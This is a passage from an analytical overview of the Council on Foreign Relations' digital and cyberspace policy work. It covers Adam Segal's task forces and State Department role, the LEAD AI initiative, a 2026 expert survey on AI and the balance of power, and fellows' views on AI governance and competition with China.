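The claim that the global internet is over covers quite different developments, such as shutdowns, which cut people off, and European privacy law, which mostly changes what companies may do with data. By the task force's own figures, data flows across borders grew about 112-fold between 2008 and 2020, and the number of shutdowns fell from 196 in 2018 to 182 in 2021, though more countries imposed them. The task force did acknowledge that hundreds of millions of people still rely on the network to connect them. Its members would probably answer that they meant the end of one open internet on American terms, which is a defensible but narrower claim.

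Supporters of an open internet could also object that giving up on it makes things worse. The Declaration for the Future of the Internet still called for a single network for all of humanity. The task force agreed with the idea behind the declaration but said that it contained no binding commitments, and that nothing suggested principles would work this time when they had failed before. This is fair criticism of the declaration as a plan, but the 2013 task force had warned that other governments use American restrictions as an excuse for their own. They could use an American announcement that the global internet is finished in the same way.

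India posed a related difficulty, because the task force wanted to attract it to the coalition but also called it the world leader in internet shutdowns. Members would have to follow the rule of law and be transparent about how they regulate the internet. The United States might lose India if it applied those conditions strictly, but relaxing them would mean the coalition protected less of the open internet than its founders intended.

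No member dissented outright. The political scientist Joseph Nye, joined by Guillermo Christensen and Amy Zegart, was more hopeful about norms. He noted that agreements on nuclear weapons took two to three decades after Hiroshima, and argued that even adversaries have selfish reasons to coordinate. He would have added a norm against attacking the internet's core infrastructure. This is a useful correction, since Russia and China need only want a working network to accept such a norm, even if they don't share American values.

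Neal Pollard, also joined by Christensen, qualified the finding that cybercrime is a threat to national security. He thought most cybercrime did not yet threaten the country's territory or political system but was becoming more dangerous as hostile governments refused to cooperate. He compared it to terrorism, which had grown from a criminal matter into a cause of two decades of war. The comparison also suggests a danger in the task force's proposal to act against criminals' servers in countries that will not do so themselves. Much of the infrastructure that hackers use is in the United States, so other governments could claim the same right. The task force saw this problem, which was one reason it asked American internet providers to clean up their networks.

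### Segal at the State Department

In April 2022 the State Department opened a Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy, five years after it eliminated an earlier cyber office. The task force welcomed the new bureau, and Fick later led it. According to Segal's Council on Foreign Relations biography, *Adam Segal*, he served there as a senior advisor from April 2023 to June 2024 and led development of the US International Cyberspace and Digital Policy Strategy. Segal later received an award for this work from the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law.

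The department published the strategy in May 2024. It centered on "digital solidarity," the idea that rights-respecting countries would be safer and richer if they developed technology, rules and skills together. This was an alternative to digital sovereignty, the pursuit of national or regional self-sufficiency, which the task force had worried about in Europe. The strategy also offered partners help with building networks and recovering from cyberattacks, much as the task force had proposed, but it kept the official goal of an open, global internet. Government strategies pass through many offices, so this one is better evidence of what the administration could agree on than of Segal's opinions.

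On AI, the strategy relied largely on voluntary arrangements. These included safety commitments by leading American companies, a code of conduct for AI developers from the G7 group of rich democracies, and a declaration on the responsible military use of AI that Washington had asked other governments to endorse. The task force's judgment about cyber norms also applies to these promises. They can help like-minded governments work together, but they put little pressure on anyone else.

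The strategy had been in place for only about eight months when the Biden administration left office in January 2025, and the next administration had no obligation to continue it. Segal's task force had seen the same weakness in Biden's 2022 data-transfer agreement with the European Union, because the American side rested on an executive order that the next president could reverse.

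## AI becomes a main subject, 2024 to 2026

By June 2026 CFR had rewritten its description of the program. In the older version, the program's subject was "keeping the global internet open, secure, and resilient," which echoes the title of the 2013 task force report. An undated copy of that version survives in *Council on Foreign Relations*, an entry in a directory kept by DISARM Framework, a project on disinformation. In it, CFR gave the number of internet users as about 4.5 billion, which fits 2019 or 2020.

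In *Digital and Cyberspace Policy Program*, as it stood on June 24, 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) writes that the program "examines how technology is reshaping global power, economic competition, and international security." CFR names four challenges: cyber threats to critical infrastructure, the fragmentation of the digital world, the governance of AI and emerging technologies, and relations between governments and technology companies. AI is only one of the four, and the larger change is that the program now studies fragmentation, which it once hoped to prevent. One might expect this after Segal's 2022 task force declared the global internet over.

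The June page lists four experts. Segal is the director, Jim Baker is senior fellow for strategic competition, Kat Duffy is senior fellow for digital and cyberspace policy, and Tony Oweke is research fellow for artificial intelligence. Oweke probably filled the post that CFR was advertising in December 2025 under the same title, *Research Fellow, Artificial Intelligence*. CFR wanted someone who could explain technology to policymakers and policy to technologists, and placed the job "under a new program" that it did not name. Segal still had his title at the end of July 2026. Duffy still had hers in mid-November, and by then CFR was also calling her director of LEAD AI.

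### Duffy and LEAD AI

Duffy came to CFR from human rights and digital policy, whereas Segal had started with China. Duffy had overseen more than $100 million in aid and philanthropy for democracy and rights at the State Department and in nonprofit groups. She had also directed a task force on a trustworthy web at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. *CFR Welcomes Kat Duffy as a Senior Fellow* listed her planned work as writing on digital issues, contributing to Net Politics and overseeing the Cyber Operations Tracker, and did not mention AI.

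Kat Duffy was working on AI by February 2024, when she discussed whether the US government could lead in regulating it in *Governance of Artificial Intelligence, With Kat Duffy* (2024), an episode of CFR's podcast The President's Inbox. Segal was still at the State Department. That November, Duffy introduced Sebastian Elbaum, CFR's first technologist in residence, to members at CFR's *Demystifying Artificial Intelligence* (2024). In May 2025 she chaired a CFR meeting on AI and national security, where Segal spoke alongside a co-founder of Anthropic.

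LEAD AI probably began in late 2025 or early 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) was calling Duffy the director of LEAD AI by April 2026. The "new program" in the job advertisement may have been LEAD AI, although Oweke is not listed on the LEAD AI team. LEAD AI's archive includes an article by Duffy on science funding whose title plays on Trump's "Big, Beautiful Bill" of 2025, but CFR could have added the article after LEAD AI began.

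The Council on Foreign Relations' LEAD AI initiative rests on the idea that decisions about deploying AI are also decisions about governance and foreign policy. CFR says the initiative brings together senior executives, engineers, officials and civil society leaders to find uses of AI that strengthen democratic principles. It also aims to define trustworthy use in practice and to work out whether such use could set American AI apart from what other countries sell. LEAD AI therefore has a commercial and strategic aim as well as a democratic one, and these could conflict if foreign buyers care mostly about price.

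So far LEAD AI has mainly published work and held meetings. By November 21, 2026, its archive held 24 items, including articles, interviews and meetings, and it has a monthly newsletter. Duffy and two outside speakers discussed the White House's dealings with AI companies over safety at *AI Safety and Governance*, a Council on Foreign Relations meeting on November 16, 2026. One of the outside speakers, Alexandra Givens, heads the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group.

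LEAD AI overlaps with Segal's program but does not appear to be a branch of it. It has its own page, three support staff and foundation funders. Duffy belongs to both, and Segal contributes to LEAD AI, but many of its authors come from elsewhere in CFR.

### The 2035 survey

From April 30 to June 16, 2026, Segal and Jessica Brandt, CFR's senior fellow for technology and national security, surveyed foreign policy experts on how AI would change the balance of power by 2035. They emailed CFR's individual and corporate members and members of the Council of Councils, an international network of foreign policy institutes. CFR released the results on July 30, with research associates Jacob Wentz and Zoë Moore as co-authors. *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* reports 362 responses, of which 237 covered every section and 119 covered only the first two, but gives no response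 rate.

Respondents placed the world of 2035 on two sliders running from 0 to 100. One was for frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems at the time. It ran from two or three actors able to build such systems to dozens. The other was for governance, and ran from common rules with enforcement in all major countries to a separate, competing framework in each. The questionnaire, the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI and the Next Global Order*, combined the two into four scenarios:

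| | Fragmented governance | Coherent governance |
|---|---|---|
| **Concentrated capability** | Contested Hegemony | Regulated Bipolarity |
| **Diffused capability** | Fragmented Multipolarity | Inclusive Governance |

Most respondents were pessimistic about governance. On a scale reversed here so that 100 means full coherence, more than 80 percent gave a score below 50 and 52 percent gave one below 30. The mean was 32. Respondents were split on capability, with 46 percent expecting concentration and 54 percent diffusion, and only 10 percent chose a score between 40 and 60. Most answers therefore fit Contested Hegemony or Fragmented Multipolarity.

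In *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, Brandt and Segal suggested that the split was about scaling laws, the observed tendency of models to improve predictably with more data, computing power and size. Frontier AI stays expensive and few can build it if these laws hold, but many can if cheaper methods replace scaling. This is a reasonable guess, but the survey had no question about scaling laws.

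The small majority for diffusion is fragile. The far end of the slider was labeled "dozens of actors," so someone who chose 65 on it might have had ten actors in mind. Views also differed greatly by age. Only 32 percent of the 95 respondents aged 65 or older expected concentration, compared with 53 percent of those aged 50 to 64 and 61 percent of those aged 35 to 49. The headline result would have been reversed without the oldest group, since about 57 percent of the other respondents in these age bands expected concentration.

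The survey also asked how seven events would change these estimates if they happened within three years. These are the main figures Brandt and Segal reported:

| Event | Frontier capability | Governance |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source model matches the frontier | More than 65% expect diffusion | – |
| Global South countries build shared computing power | More than 65% expect diffusion | – |
| State takes over a leading AI lab | More than 60% expect concentration | – |
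| Serious AI accident | More than 60% expect concentration | More than 70% expect more coherence |
| US-China conflict | 53% expect concentration | 53% expect more fragmentation |
| Binding international treaty | 43% expect concentration | More than 70% expect more coherence |
| Large protests against AI | 54% expect little effect | 44% expect more coherence, 35% little effect |

Based on these answers, an accident would push the world toward Regulated Bipolarity, and a US-China conflict would push it toward Contested Hegemony. Brandt and Segal were surprised that so many respondents thought a treaty would concentrate capability. They suggested that respondents were thinking of nuclear arms control, which limited the number of countries with nuclear weapons.

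The largest group of respondents thought a binding agreement, if one emerged, would be a bilateral deal between the United States and China. Three-quarters expected nonstate actors to gain leverage over states, and almost 70 percent thought AI labs and large technology firms would gain the most of any nonstate actors. About 68 percent expected productivity gains to go mainly to rich countries or a few private actors. Only 5 percent thought domestic institutions would keep pace with AI, and respondents generally expected military uses of AI to make war between great powers more likely.

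Brandt and Segal's summary overstates their data in two places. They wrote that more than 70 percent of respondents considered a serious accident the most likely trigger for change, but the question covered only what an accident would do if it occurred. They also wrote that 64 percent thought poorer countries could benefit meaningfully only if developers built AI in a fundamentally different way. The closest option on the questionnaire was that AI becomes cheap and widely accessible, which could happen without that change.

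Brandt and Segal acknowledged that the sample does not represent the wider population, and it does not represent AI researchers or the world's foreign policy experts very well either. Among the 232 people who gave personal details, 84 percent were based in North America, 68 percent were men and 41 percent were at least 65 years old. Africa, Latin America, the Middle East and South and Southeast Asia each accounted for less than 1 percent, so the answers about poorer countries come almost entirely from people outside them. Only 39 percent rated their knowledge of AI at four or five out of five, while 73 percent did so for international relations.

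The survey therefore shows reasonably well what people close to CFR expect, especially their doubts about governance, which are too widely shared for age alone to explain. It is not a reliable guide to what 2035 will be like, and the respondents expressed little confidence in their estimates.

### Segal and Duffy on AI

In *The AI Balance of Power* (2026), Segal described a contest in which the United States and China are far ahead of everyone else. In 2024 the United States produced 40 notable models, China 15 and Europe three. In May 2025 the United States had about 75 percent of the world's performance in AI chip clusters and China 15 percent. Countries such as India and Japan hope to specialize, or to benefit from using AI widely even if others invent it. Segal doubted that they could become independent. He thought they might never catch up if frontier models keep needing huge amounts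 of money and energy and also start to speed up AI research.

He was more concerned about the balance of power between American companies and their government. The leading labs understand their models better than regulators do, and could set standards before governments act or cut weaker countries off from computing power. He compared $3.3 billion of federal spending on nondefense AI research in 2025 with more than $109 billion of private American investment in AI in 2024. This somewhat exaggerates the gap, because the federal figure leaves out military research and the private figure includes more than research, but correcting for both would still leave the private figure larger.

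Segal considered the Chinese Communist Party's firm control of its technology companies an advantage for China. In the United States, by contrast, Anthropic and the Pentagon had fallen out over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk while the military was using the company's Claude model in operations in Iran. Segal recommended that Washington build strong relations with the labs, keep regulation friendly to innovation and avoid politicizing the relationship. These recommendations extend to AI his argument about government and business in *The Hacked World Order*. They do little to address his own warning that a lab with superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability in every field) could use it to seize power, because good relations would not protect the government from a lab that no longer needed it.

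Duffy also worries about the concentration of power, but mainly from the public's point of view. At a September 2026 panel, recorded in Hendrix's *AI Governance Reaches Crisis Point Ahead of Trump-Xi Summit* (2026), she said the United States should rely on its traditional strengths, including openness, due process and accountability. She wanted Americans to know who finances AI companies and what their taxes pay for. Her example was a data center in Memphis that had harmed people living nearby. She thought the permitting rules would have protected them if officials had not cut the process short. The example supports her case for enforcing existing law more than her case for financial transparency, which would probably need new rules.

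In October she answered students' questions in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Your Students Asked About AI. A CFR Expert Answered*. She did not fear that AI would end humanity. She was more worried about a small group of people and companies gaining economic and political power, and about criminals and militias using AI to work faster. She gave no substantial argument against the extinction risk, though the format was poorly suited to one. She encouraged students to look to state and local governments, which decide how schools and police use AI but have limited influence over how the labs build their models.

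Duffy also questioned the idea of a race with China, since nobody agrees where the finish line is. She expected each country to be ahead in some areas, and said of the United States that "we're losing to ourselves." She still wanted American leadership, because technology from authoritarian countries would make it easier for governments to control their citizens. Segal sees the competition more as a contest for national power, but he also thinks the United States could lose its lead through mistakes at home.

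### AI work elsewhere at CFR

Much of CFR's writing on AI comes from fellows it does not list under Segal's program. *How 2026 Could Decide the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (McGuire, Duffy and colleagues, January 2026) collects six fellows' views on the year ahead, and only Segal and Duffy were from the program. The other four were Brandt, Chris McGuire, Michael Horowitz and Vinh Nguyen, whose title is senior fellow for artificial intelligence. Elbaum, now an adjunct fellow, briefed state and local officials in November at CFR's *Global Rules and Risks Shaping AI Policy* (2026), for which more than 470 people had signed up.

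McGuire, who led US-China AI policy at the National Security Council under President Biden, thinks a serious AI agreement with China is very unlikely for now. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China* (September 2026), he argued that rivals had limited strategic weapons only when they were equal overall or when one had concluded it could not win. China is behind but still expects to catch up. Before the Beijing summit that spring, his *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* had proposed limiting talks to safety and greatly tightening export controls, which would widen the American lead from eight months to eighteen or twenty-four. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* points to another path. In 2024 both governments said that humans would control nuclear weapons, because each already thought this wise,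 and neither made its restraint depend on the other's.

Connor Martin, a visiting fellow, used to negotiate security agreements with companies at the Treasury Department. The law required those agreements to be effective, verifiable and enforceable. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* (October 2026), he applied that standard to the accord that President Trump and six technology companies had signed two days earlier. The companies wrote that they "believe" each of them "should" adopt controls and audits, and used "will" only for a promise to meet regularly. Martin thought the companies would keep racing until safety failures hurt them more than falling behind.

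Both men expect promises to fail unless the incentives behind them change, but they differ over whose incentives matter most. McGuire wants to convince Beijing that it has lost the race, while Martin wants to make racing less profitable for American companies. The two aims could conflict, because money and computing power that a lab moves into safety cannot also be used to extend its lead. McGuire still supports some regulation, and in *The Coming AI Backlash* he wanted the government to be able to test advanced models before their release, as it does with medicines.

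His reliance on export controls also sets him apart from the 2019 task force that Segal directed, which thought outpacing China would work better than slowing it down. Segal made no recommendation on export controls in his 2026 essay.

### AI companies' ties to CFR

The funders that CFR names for its main AI projects are foundations that do not develop AI. The MacArthur Foundation, the Hewlett Foundation and Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors fund LEAD AI, and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation supported the project behind the survey.

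CFR as a whole has closer ties to the industry through its corporate members. Google and Facebook (now Meta), which both develop large AI models, were members in 2015. This doesn't show whether they are members today, or whether OpenAI and Anthropic are. CFR invited corporate members, among others, to take the 2035 survey, and 10 percent of the respondents who gave their sector worked for AI labs or infrastructure companies. They were too few to have produced the main results, and they had no clear interest in telling CFR that governance would fail.

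CFR's stated safeguard is its rule against taking institutional positions. The rule makes clear who is responsible for an argument, but readers still can't see from it which companies pay dues. The fellows' published work shows little sign of deference to the industry. Martin called the companies' accord toothless, Duffy wanted more disclosure of who funds them, and Brandt and Segal wrote that the labs "remain unaccountable to governments or the publics they affect." Segal's call for regulation that supports innovation is closer to what the companies want, but he had argued for cooperation between government and technology firms since 2016.
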